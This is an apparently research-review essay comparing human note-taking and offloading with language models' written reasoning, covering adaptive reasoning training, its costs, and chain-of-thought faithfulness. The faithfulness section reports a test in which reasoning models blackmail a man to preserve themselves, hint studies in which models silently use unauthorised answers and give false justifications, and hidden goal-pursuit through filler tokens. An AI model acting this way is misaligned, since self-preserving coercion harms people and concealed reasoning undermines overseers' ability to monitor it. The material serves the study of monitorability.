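When people had to wait for each look at a pattern, they memorised more of it. A model may respond differently to a restriction. Sun and colleagues switched off reasoning in GPT-5.6-luna while it worked as an agent, and compared results on the tasks it solved at every setting. Without reasoning, it averaged 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. It seems to have replaced written thought with another external process, trial and error in its environment.

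The human experiments suggested that a small penalty matters most on problems of moderate difficulty. Researchers do not seem to have tested this in models, and the break-even rule predicts something different. If a model already writes on every problem, a small penalty should first remove the writing that adds little, which is the text on very easy or hopeless problems.

### Training a model to choose

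Some developers train a model to decide for each question whether to write out its reasoning before answering. The obvious method is to reward correct answers and add a small bonus if they are immediate. This can cause what *Learning When to Think* (2026) calls "routing collapse". If one mode gets slightly more reward, the model uses it more, so training reinforces it more, until the model stops using the other.

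Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, avoid this by forcing the model to try both modes equally often. Their method trains only the token that makes the choice:

1. They first teach the model two openings. A single line break leads into written reasoning, and a double one closes the reasoning section at once and leads to the answer. The model generates solutions in both modes, and the researchers train it on 20,000 correct ones of each kind.
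2. They select about 1,000 questions, half easy and half hard, and leave out those that the model rarely solves even with reasoning.
3. For each question, the model makes eight attempts in each mode. Let *C*<sub>short</sub> and *C*<sub>long</sub> be the numbers of correct answers. Every short attempt earns (1 + 1/16) × *C*<sub>short</sub>, and every long one earns *C*<sub>long</sub>.
4. They compare each reward with others in the same mode, across all the questions in the batch: *A* = (reward − average) ÷ standard deviation.
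5. They raise the probability of an opening when *A* is positive and lower it when *A* is negative. A penalty keeps the model close to the version from step 1, and the rest of the text doesn't affect the update.

Suppose that short attempts in a batch average 4 correct out of 8 with a standard deviation of 3, and long ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 2. This example leaves out the 1/16. On an easy question, short and long attempts both get all 8 right. The short attempts score (8 − 4) ÷ 3 = 1.33 and the long ones score (8 − 6) ÷ 2 = 1, so a model that started at even odds becomes more likely to answer at once. If a hard question gets 0 correct short attempts and 6 correct long ones, the scores are −1.33 and 0, and the model becomes more likely to reason first.

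In the published formula, the extra 1/16 meant to favour shorter answers cancels out at step 4, because it multiplies every short reward, their average and their standard deviation by the same factor. Any reduction in text must come from something else, such as the comparison within each mode.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B on three sets of competition problems. The last column is what the original model would score if it picked questions to reason about at random, equally often:

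| | Always reasons | Never reasons | Trained: share reasoned | Trained: accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.6% | 84.1% | 25% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 25.4% | 56% | 52.9% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8% | 20.8% | 53% | 42.5% | 44.2% |

The trained model reasoned more often on the two harder sets. Within MATH-500, it seems to have chosen which questions to reason about better than chance. It did no better than chance within the AIME sets, where it answered nearly half of the questions immediately, which greatly lowered its accuracy. The comparison is rough because training may also have changed how accurate each mode is.

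A fixed penalty per token wouldn't necessarily correct this. On MATH-500, reasoning adds 12.5 points for about 3,700 extra tokens, and on AIME 2025 it adds 44 points for about 13,800. The break-even penalties are almost the same (0.000034 and 0.000032 per token, if a correct answer is worth 1), so a penalty high enough to stop the model reasoning about a typical MATH-500 question would also stop it on AIME 2025. A budget that depends on the problem, like Kimi K3's, can differ between the two.

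The method's main advantage is that it needs only about 2% as much training compute as AdaptThink, an earlier method that trains on the whole response. But AdaptThink is better at choosing when to reason. On a smaller model, its average accuracy over MATH-500 and AIME 2024 was 56.5%, compared with 51.3% for the newer method and 56.3% for the original model, which always reasoned. AdaptThink reasoned on only 23% of the MATH-500 questions and 60% of the AIME questions.

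Other methods also generally lead models to reason more often on harder questions. With *When2Think* (2026), a model reasons on about 20% of the easiest MATH-500 questions and over 70% of the hardest. The model in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) answers up to 77.6% of MATH-500 questions without reasoning, but skips reasoning less often on the harder AIME questions.

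These models have learned when writing helps, but they may be going by what a hard question looks like rather than judging their own ability. Kim and colleagues found only a weak link between the probability of the short opening and the model's accuracy.

### Does confidence predict when a model needs to write?

In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) had models answer directly first, then asked again with reasoning only if confidence in the first answer was low. They measured confidence in four ways: a number the model states, its reply when asked whether the answer is true, the perplexity of the answer, and the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. Confidence in the first answer is the right kind to compare with Gilbert's experiments, because the model gives that answer without help.

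In a realistic version of the test, this cut the use of reasoning by 25–30% with no loss of accuracy, but no single measure of confidence worked for every model. The probability gap worked well for GPT-OSS-20B, whose stated confidence often did worse than choosing at random. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked best for Qwen3-32B. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, no measure consistently beat random choice. Confidence therefore gives some indication of when a model needs to write out its reasoning, but in this experiment a separate program, rather than the model, acted on it.

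*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models themselves act on their confidence. Nine models rated how confident they were before and after solving each of 100 problems. Most were more accurate when they were more confident. Anthropic's models often wrote shorter reasoning when they were confident, while several open models wrote longer reasoning. No model consistently reasoned longer when its confidence was low.

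The researchers then added a program that made the model try again when its two ratings suggested a mistake. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on 1,859 questions from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. Always making four attempts and picking the best scored 53.7%.

The models resemble the seven-year-olds who knew they would forget but didn't set more reminders. However, Cao and colleagues asked the models whether they felt they knew the answer, and then let them reason. A high rating could mean that the model already knew the answer or that it could work it out in writing. Only the first is a reason to write less. The letter task had the same flaw. To avoid it, researchers would need to ask models to rate their chance of success *without* writing.

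Models also do badly at choosing their effort level in advance. When Sun and colleagues let them pick a level from a task's description, the models' choices had no consistent advantage over random ones. Starting at the lowest level and moving to the highest only after an outside check had found a mistake worked better. On a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 88.6% of the time with this method, compared with 83.0% at a fixed high level, and the cost was 17.4% lower. Some of that gain may come from having a second try.

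*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows that models' confidence influences whether they decline to answer factual questions. The study doesn't establish whether confidence also controls written reasoning, so the human account is still an analogy in that case.

### Long answers to easy questions

On the easiest questions in MATH-500, an ordinary reasoning model writes 1,199 tokens on average. The version trained with *When2Think* writes 619 and still gets 95.8% of these questions right. *Think How to Think* (2025) found that a reasoning model's answers were around 400% longer than those of a similar model that writes short solutions, both on grade-school problems and on harder competition problems.

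The training reward can lead a model to write out more reasoning than a task needs. In *ADaPT*'s (2026) experiments, a model rewarded mainly for correct answers used slow reasoning on almost everything, including easy tasks. A model trained to balance accuracy against length mostly answered easy tasks quickly, with similar accuracy. This is fairly direct evidence because it compares different training on the same tasks.

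A model can learn to write long traces by imitation but match their length to the problem less closely. Hu and Wang describe an experiment in which smaller models learned by copying a reasoning model's text. These models still wrote long traces, but the correlation between trace length and human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

The human reminder bias is measured against each person's own break-even point, so it isn't directly comparable to the length of a model's answer to an easy question. An equivalent measure for models would vary the penalty per token and find where the model stops writing. If writing breaks even at a penalty of 0.000375 but the model continues until the penalty reaches 0.0006, it writes too much. Answer length alone doesn't show this, particularly if training didn't penalize tokens at all. In that case, the model did what it was rewarded for, and only the user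 who pays for the text has a reason to call it excessive.

Models also err in a different direction from people. People on average use too many reminders, whereas *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models tend to reason too long on simple problems and too little on complex ones. In people, the effects of practice on long lists carry over to short ones. There is only partial evidence of something similar in models. Different rewards produce different habits, but we would need another experiment to show whether a few long solutions earlier in a conversation make a model write more on the next easy question.

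### Who or what makes the choice

When a person writes down a list of letters, we can usually say that the person chose to. With a model, the same 3,000 tokens of reasoning could have several causes, and separating them takes different comparisons:

| Cause | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A user or developer setting | Same model and question, different setting |
| A router, which sends each question to a particular model or mode | Same question, sent directly to each model or mode |
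| The training reward | Same question and setting, copies of a model trained with different rewards |
| The model's response to the question | Same model and setting, different questions |

The program in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiment is a simple router. Kim and colleagues say that GPT-5 and Claude also rely on routing that users cannot inspect. If so, a short answer may only reflect how the question was routed.

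*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* gives examples of two other causes. Changing GPT-5's effort setting from minimal to low raised the cost of its reasoning nearly thirtyfold. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning cost about three times as much when a choice included a suggested default, even though its setting was unchanged and nobody had asked it to think harder.

Training also limits how much a higher effort setting can improve reasoning. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that early reasoning models stopped improving once their chains of thought were longer than those in training, while some recent models continue to improve well beyond that length. A user who raises the effort level on an early model may therefore get more text without better reasoning.

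Even the last row of the table doesn't show that the model judged how much to write, because it may have already learned how to respond to that type of question. In some studies that appear to involve note-taking, the model doesn't choose whether to take notes. The notes in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* were automatic, so they could show whether notes help a model but not when it would make them. The distinction also matters to overseers, because a model that writes less after an update may have become better at silent reasoning, or the developer may only have changed the default effort level.

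## What writing things down costs people and models

Making a note takes effort, and people make fewer notes when it takes more effort. They also tend to remember less of what they have written down or could look up again. Written reasoning takes a model time and computation, and on some tasks it makes the answers worse.

### Faster copying, weaker memory

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured both sides of this trade-off in the pattern-copying task. The 172 students used a tablet to copy 20 patterns, each with 12 pictures of everyday objects. They could see the original or their copy, but never both at once. For half the students, the original took two seconds to open.

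After doing other tasks, the students took a surprise test. They had to rebuild each pattern from memory, choosing from its 12 pictures and 12 new ones.

| | No delay | Two-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the original, per pattern | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Objects copied correctly after the first look | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Time per pattern, not counting the delays | 49 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Objects later put back in the right place, out of 12 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

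The students who could look freely finished sooner and copied just as accurately, but they later remembered the positions of about one fewer object per pattern. Within each group, those who looked more often remembered less (r = −0.58 and −0.69). A statistical analysis linked most of the advantage of the students with the delay to how they copied, rather than to the two-second delay itself, when they could have rehearsed.

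In the second experiment, with 172 new students and patterns of eight objects, the researchers told half of the students about the memory test in advance. Without a delay, the students who knew about the test looked 2.0 times per pattern, compared with 2.5 for those who didn't, and later put 5.2 objects in the right place, compared with 4.2.

The third experiment, again with 172 students, directly controlled how often they looked. Half could place only one object after each look, so they had to look at least 12 times per pattern.

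| | Looks per pattern | Time per pattern | Objects put back in the right place, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to choose, not told about the test | 3.7 | 43 seconds | 4.7 |
| Free to choose, told | 3.8 | 45 seconds | 5.2 |
| One object per look, not told | 12.4 | 35 seconds | 1.8 |
| One object per look, told | 12.3 | 45 seconds | 4.2 |

Copying one object at a time takes little memory, so it leaves attention free for learning the pattern. The students who expected a test seem to have used that attention, and they remembered object positions about as well as the students who copied as they liked. Those who didn't expect a test finished quickly and remembered very little. Offloading therefore doesn't have to weaken memory if people have a reason to learn the material.

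But the students who knew about the test also spent ten seconds longer on each pattern, and Grinschgl and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time could explain part of the improvement. The recovery was also incomplete, since these students still recognised slightly fewer objects than those who had copied freely. Knowing about the test didn't make students in the free groups look less often, although it had in the second experiment, so it isn't clear that people realise looking more often weakens their memory.

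Megan Kelly, a psychologist who studies offloading, reports that people who expect external help often do at least 0.8 standard deviations worse when they have to rely on memory. They may also recall words that weren't in the material. In *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, people who had been offloading recalled an average of 2.6 such words, compared with 1.15 for people who had not.

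### Saving one list to learn another

If a note lets people stop rehearsing something, they should have more attention for whatever comes next. In *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, Stone and Storm asked 20 students to study a file of ten nouns for 20 seconds. The students either saved the file, knowing they could study it again before its test, or closed it for good, and then studied a second list. They recalled 43% of the second list after saving the first and 33% after closing it.

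Saving the first list helped only when the saved file was useful. Stone and Storm repeated the experiment with 48 students and gave half of them a folder that produced an error message whenever they tried to reopen a list. These students recalled 35% of the second list whether or not they had saved the first. Students with a working folder recalled 39% if they had saved the first list and 30% if they hadn't. In another experiment, saving a list of only two words made no difference, presumably because two words are easy to keep in mind.

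Capturing information doesn't always bring this benefit. In *Digital amnesia*, Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026) ran seven experiments with 892 students, who took screenshots of some artworks and only looked at others. The students remembered the ones they had captured less well, and taking screenshots didn't reliably improve their memory for later pictures or their arithmetic. But most of the experiments didn't ask them to memorise anything, so a screenshot may not have saved them any work. Stone and Storm's students still had a test to take on the first list, and saving the list let them put it aside.

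### When someone changes the notes

People who rely on a record may not notice if someone alters it. *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants heard lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed them into a file. The screen went dark for 30 seconds while they counted backwards, and they then used the file to write down the words they had heard. The fourth time the screen went dark, the researcher secretly added a word to the file.

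All 72 participants in the first experiment copied out the added word. Nineteen of them gave it a confidence of zero, so copying the word doesn't prove that they believed it had been read out. Still, when the word was in the middle of the list, average confidence that it had been read out was 79%, compared with 89% for the real words. When the researchers said afterwards that they might have added a word, only 28% of these participants could pick it out. In a later experiment, 120 people judged the words one at a time with the file in view, and 78% accepted the added word.

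The change also affected what people remembered once the file was gone. In the second experiment, 60% of participants said the added word had been on the final list, close to the 66% for words that had been on it. In the third, the figures were just under half and 70%. Some people may have remembered seeing the word in the file and mistaken that for hearing it. Participants made similar mistakes with words from the previous list, accepting 35–40% of them, but almost never with completely new words.

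A model's written reasoning is open to the same kind of interference, and researchers edit it to find out whether the model's answer depends on it.

### Losing the notes

People who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start, according to *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information* (2025). Those who lost their notes may have made less effort to memorise the material, but *Let it go*, a study of reminders, points out that the surprise of losing an expected aid could also disrupt them.

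In *Get the unbalance right*, Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people practise a skill with an aid and then have to do without it. Participants planned the shortest route through eight places on a map that also showed ten irrelevant ones, following two rules about the order of visits. In the first experiment, some of the 137 students practised while marking the map with a pen. When they then worked without the pen, they took about 70 seconds longer per map. Students who practised without a pen were only about 30 seconds faster when they got one.

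In the second experiment, 167 people worked online with maps that already had the useful marks drawn on them. Some maps had four kinds of aid, and others had only two, which highlighted the start, the finish and the places to visit.

| Aids in practice | Aids in the test | Time per map in practice | Time per map in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 146 seconds | 267 seconds |
| Two | None | 141 seconds | 253 seconds |
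| None | Four | 204 seconds | 142 seconds |
| None | Two | 209 seconds | 159 seconds |
| None | None | 236 seconds | 218 seconds |

Losing the aids slowed people by nearly two minutes per map, whereas gaining them saved about one minute. In the test, the people who lost the aids were slower than the group that never had any. They were also slower than beginners, since the three groups that started without aids averaged about 216 seconds on their first maps. Having had less practice at unaided planning therefore may not explain why they were slower. The comparison with beginners is my own and uses maps that were similar but not identical, so it is only suggestive.

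Florean and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a change of method. With the places highlighted, people can see a rough route at a glance and refine it. Without the marks, they have to remember positions and plan one region at a time, and the easier method they have just learned interferes. Consistent with this explanation, the imbalance between the effects of losing and gaining the pen disappeared among people with good spatial working memory. These effects all appeared within a single session, and Florean and colleagues describe worries about a long-term loss of ability as mainly speculative so far.

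### Tokens and waiting time

Each token of reasoning takes another forward pass, so longer reasoning takes more time and costs more money. Even a five-digit multiplication takes seventy tokens of working in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and current models write far more on harder questions. In the physical reasoning test described earlier, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about seven times as much at high effort as at low effort. At 100 tokens a second, the wait would rise from about 5 seconds to 33.

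Written reasoning also slows training, because in reinforcement learning the model has to write out every attempt before it can be graded. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) lists delay, running costs and the length of these training attempts as reasons to replace written reasoning with something shorter.

Much of the reasoning text comes after the model could have answered. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compared the full length of models' reasoning with the shortest opening stretch from which the correct answer could be recovered. The full text was much longer, especially in mathematics. The difference overstates how much text a developer could cut, because finding the shortest stretch requires knowing the correct answer. A model that stopped at its first plausible answer would sometimes be wrong.

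### Mistakes that later steps inherit

Writing can also preserve a mistake. If a model writes the wrong carried digit in a long multiplication, every later pass takes that digit as input, much as the participants in the altered-list experiments accepted what was in the file. Suppose each of the seventy tokens has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the model never corrects itself. The chance that all of the working is right is then

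0.99<sup>70</sup> ≈ 0.49

or about even odds. At 99.9% per token, it is 93%.

Real models can do better than this. In work by He and colleagues, small networks tracked long lists of shuffled objects without a mistake, and reasoning models learn to go back and check their steps. Silent computation can also go wrong partway, and it leaves no written step for the model to check.

*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) attributes a loss of accuracy in MedGemma, a model trained on medical text, to compounding errors. Asking the model to reason step by step turned 750 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 512, which lowered its accuracy on 4,183 questions by 5.7 percentage points. The paper notes that over 90% of the reasoning in the main pattern of failure was longer than 500 characters. But 500 characters is only about a paragraph, and the successful reasoning may have been just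 as long.

One of the paper's examples also suggests that a model can lose the right answer by continuing to reason. In a case of organophosphate poisoning, the model correctly identified the condition and atropine's role as the antidote, but then kept deliberating and chose neostigmine, which would have made the patient worse.

### Tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey, reports that accuracy commonly rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then falls. Some of this could be because harder questions produce longer reasoning, so comparisons on the same questions are more useful. In one such comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse at high effort than at medium effort on the physical reasoning test.

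*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on character-level tasks with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at a palindrome test, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on tasks it could already do almost perfectly. The paper suggests that written reasoning makes the output format more variable, which matters most when a model has little room to improve. If so, part of the loss may come from how the model presents its answer rather than from worse reasoning.

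These losses are much smaller than what reasoning adds elsewhere. On Greenblatt's competition problems, it roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy.

### Can a model lose a skill by writing?

People may lose a skill through lack of practice because what they do changes their brains. A model's weights stay the same while it answers questions, so writing out a million sums would not change its ability to do the next one internally.

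Training is different because it changes the weights. Reinforcement learning that rewards written solutions could in principle weaken silent reasoning, just as practice with aids may have hurt unaided planning. The leading models show no obvious sign of this. GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.5 at answering immediately, and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 could use filler to pursue a simple hidden goal alongside its main task, without being explicitly trained to. But better pretraining might be hiding a loss from later training. A direct test would compare one base model's immediate answers before and after reinforcement learning.

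Training can also teach a model to do internally what it used to write out. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) introduced a method called stepwise internalization:

1. The researchers train a model on questions with full working, followed by the answer.
2. They delete a few tokens of the working from the training examples and continue training, so the model has to produce the rest without them.
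3. They keep deleting tokens until only the question and the answer remain.

The number of deleted tokens grows steadily. If Δ is the number removed in each epoch (one pass through the training data), *T* is the number of training steps in an epoch and *t* is the number of steps so far, then

tokens removed = Δ × *t* ÷ *T*, rounded down.

With Δ = 8, the method would delete the last of the seventy tokens of a five-digit multiplication during the ninth epoch. Even small deletions can make training unstable, so at each stage the method occasionally deletes some extra tokens to prepare the model for the next stage. Florean and colleagues' participants lost their aids all at once, without such preparation.

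*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) used probes to examine a model after this kind of training. Probes are small programs that try to read a particular result from the activations at each layer. They found the intermediate results in order across successive layers, so the model had worked through the steps internally. In a model that was only told to skip the working, they found the first and last results but hardly any in between. That model may have taken a shortcut to the answer, though a probe can also miss a result that is there.

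The trained model had trouble with longer problems. As the number of steps grew, each result appeared in a later layer, and on five-step problems the model had no layers left for the fourth and fifth steps. The network's depth therefore limits how many written steps training can move into it.

Some long calculations need much less depth than their written form suggests. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer can learn to internalize parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of ones. A running tally of 64 bits takes about 64 steps, but combining them in pairs, as the helpers did with the swaps, takes six rounds. Training removes the written results in stages that match these rounds, and replaces them with zeros so that the network has the same number of positions to compute in. The proof relies on this parallel method, so it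 doesn't show that calculations without such a method can be internalized.

### Which costs lead developers to cut visible reasoning

Visible reasoning adds token costs and waiting time to every answer, which gives developers their most consistent reason to shorten it. They can cut a good deal of it without losing accuracy, particularly on easy questions. Removing all of it is much less attractive when a model still depends on it, as Opus 4.5 did on the competition problems.

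Stepwise internalization could remove the written reasoning while keeping the accuracy. *Thinking Without Words* does something similar for harder reasoning. It replaces long written explanations with a short sequence of abstract tokens, and reports that the model keeps the benefit of reasoning. The developer would save most of the cost, but an overseer would see abstract tokens instead of sentences.

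When reasoning lowers accuracy on a task, developers have a reason to switch it off for that task, but not in general. Mistakes carried over from earlier steps could justify either less text or more, because a model can use extra steps to check its work. People worry that their skills will fade if they rely on writing, but this is no reason for developers to cut reasoning when a model is answering questions, because its weights don't change.

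This calculation leaves out what overseers lose when the reasoning is not written down, unless the developer deliberately includes it. *Thinking Without Words* also criticizes written reasoning because the text can misrepresent what the model is doing. If that is true of most reasoning, overseers would lose less than it seems if the text were removed, although even an incomplete account can reveal a plan to cheat.

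## Whether the written steps produce the answer and give the real reasons

When a developer removes written reasoning, how much overseers lose depends on its faithfulness, meaning how closely the text reflects what produced the answer. A chain of thought can be unfaithful in at least two ways, which can occur separately. The model may have settled on its answer first, so that the steps played no part, or the steps may leave out something that influenced the answer, such as a hint in the prompt.

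Nobody has a full record of a model's internal reasoning to compare with the written steps, so every test is indirect. Researchers damage the written steps, insert something into the prompt, or look for the answer in the model's activations.

### Cutting and corrupting the steps

If a model relies on its written steps, damaging them should change its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning was about four sentences long, which is short by today's standards. The researchers cut it off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another test, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the first model continued from there.

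In one question, 30% of the Huhulians, an invented people, own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its written working to 20%. The model arrived at 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it used what it had written, at least on this question.

To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of its reasoning came before the point where they cut it off or inserted a mistake. They then measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means these changes never altered the answer, and a larger area means the model relied more on its written reasoning.

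| Task | Area, text cut short | Area, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied on its written reasoning most in algebra, where it did badly without that reasoning, and hardly at all on easy science questions. LogiQA fits this pattern less well, because reasoning changed many of the model's answers there but barely improved its accuracy. A gain in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a model relies on its written reasoning.

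Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning in text changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, reliance fell as models grew and rose as there were more numbers to add. Both results make sense if a model uses its text mainly for what it can't do internally.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This didn't improve accuracy, so they concluded that the benefit of reasoning didn't come from the extra computation alone. When they had another model reword the reasoning, accuracy didn't fall, so they concluded that the benefit didn't come from a code hidden in the wording either. Claude Opus 4.5 and some other recent models do better with filler, so the result with dots no longer holds in general.

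Editing tests have weaknesses whether or not the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may have noticed the planted mistake and corrected it, or it may also have worked out the answer internally. If the answer changes, the model must have read the text, but something the text doesn't mention may also have influenced the answer.

### Letting the model write its own replacement

Edited text may also be unlike anything the model would have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, avoided this by resampling. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compared what happened when the same idea came up again with what happened when it didn't. Models often bring back a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the researchers repeated the cut until the idea stayed out of the whole text. They measured its effect as

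effect = sum over all outcomes of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

where *q* is the probability of an outcome with the idea in the text and *p* is its probability without it. If removing the idea changes nothing, the effect is 0.

They applied this to a test scenario in which a model can blackmail a man called Kyle over an affair, apparently to preserve itself. Four reasoning models sometimes blackmailed him, and wrote sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these sentences usually took one to four attempts, and their effect was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes and natural logarithms, 0.003 would be a shift from 50% to about 54%. Sentences in which the model planned the threat had a larger effect.

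Macar and colleagues think sentences like the one about survival are closer to rationalisations written after the fact than to real reasons for the blackmail. I'm more cautious, because the test removes the sentence but not whatever in the network led the model to write it. A tendency towards self-preservation could still influence the model without appearing in the text. But the experiment is good evidence that a stated motive can have very little effect on what the model does, so overseers shouldn't assume that a reason is real because the model wrote it down.

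Resampling can also check older editing tests. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail reasoning. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other models had almost no effect. When the model itself had produced the sentence at that point, the effect was much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped completely. Tests with handwritten edits can therefore make a model seem less dependent on its written reasoning than it is.

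### Planting a hint

Hint tests check whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. The method goes back to a 2023 paper by Turpin and others. According to the critical post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the researchers built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it.

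Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models. The researchers asked a question with and without a hint, such as "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]" or an answer hidden in made-up metadata. When a model had used the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. These were the rates:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
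|---|---|---|
| Average over all types of hint | 25% | 39% |
| More worrying hints, such as an answer obtained by unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

The texts that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Some of these texts gave a false justification for the hinted answer.

In a further experiment, Anthropic trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers matching a hint. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar result in arithmetic, where a model trained in the ordinary way increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. The paper also changed the hinted number separately in the prompt and in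 the chain of thought, to see which one affected the answer. This helps because a model can mention a hint in its text and still take the number directly from the prompt.

Later models mention hints more often, but it is hard to say by how much. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of hint. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

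DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the provider may have updated the model. The choice of judge certainly matters. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
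|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer is in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The problem is clearest in the row about the professor, where the phrase search counted any mention of the professor's opinion, but Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model can mention the professor, appear to reach its own conclusion, and still choose the professor's answer.

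In Young's results, models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules most often and hints that involved social pressure least often. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. However, overseers cannot rely on models to report whatever looks improper, because in Anthropic's test R1 mentioned the worrying hints less often than hints in general.

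What overseers find also depends on whether they read the reasoning or the final reply. A simple keyword search found some acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Hint tests can also count lucky guesses as silent use of a hint. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 hard science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If 30 of every 100 apparent uses of a hint were chance, and the model never mentioned the hint in those cases, a measured mention rate of 25% would become 25 out of 70, or 36%. Anthropic's 2025 study corrected for random guessing, though METR notes the correction may be too small when a model can rule out some of the options. Chance could therefore explain part of the low rates, but probably not most of them.

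Models also often ignore the hint, which leaves researchers with only a small and possibly unusual set of cases to judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of METR's hints more than 85% of the time, and Anthropic had similar trouble when it tested Claude Opus 4.

A chain of thought can omit something that influenced the answer and still help to produce that answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) took cases that a hint test had classed as unfaithful and replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the paper counted the text as faithful, because the model had been using it. I think "used but incomplete" describes these cases better, because the steps helped to produce the answer but didn't tell the reader about the hint.

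### Finding the answer before the text gives it

An activation test asks whether the network already holds an answer that the text hasn't reached. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the first part of its reasoning:

- A probe, trained on other questions, predicts the answer from the model's activations.
- The researchers interrupt the model and make it answer immediately.
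- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and reports which answer it has indicated, if any.

If the probe does much better than the reader at the same point, the model's text still reads as undecided when its activations already indicate an answer. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU, where most questions mainly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, whose harder science questions usually take several steps. On the recall questions, the probe was accurate from the beginning, and the reader matched it only much later. They also measured how differently the two accuracies rose as the text went on. A value near 0 means the accuracies rose together, as they should if each written step brings the model closer to its answer.

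| Model | MMLU (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (hard, several steps) |
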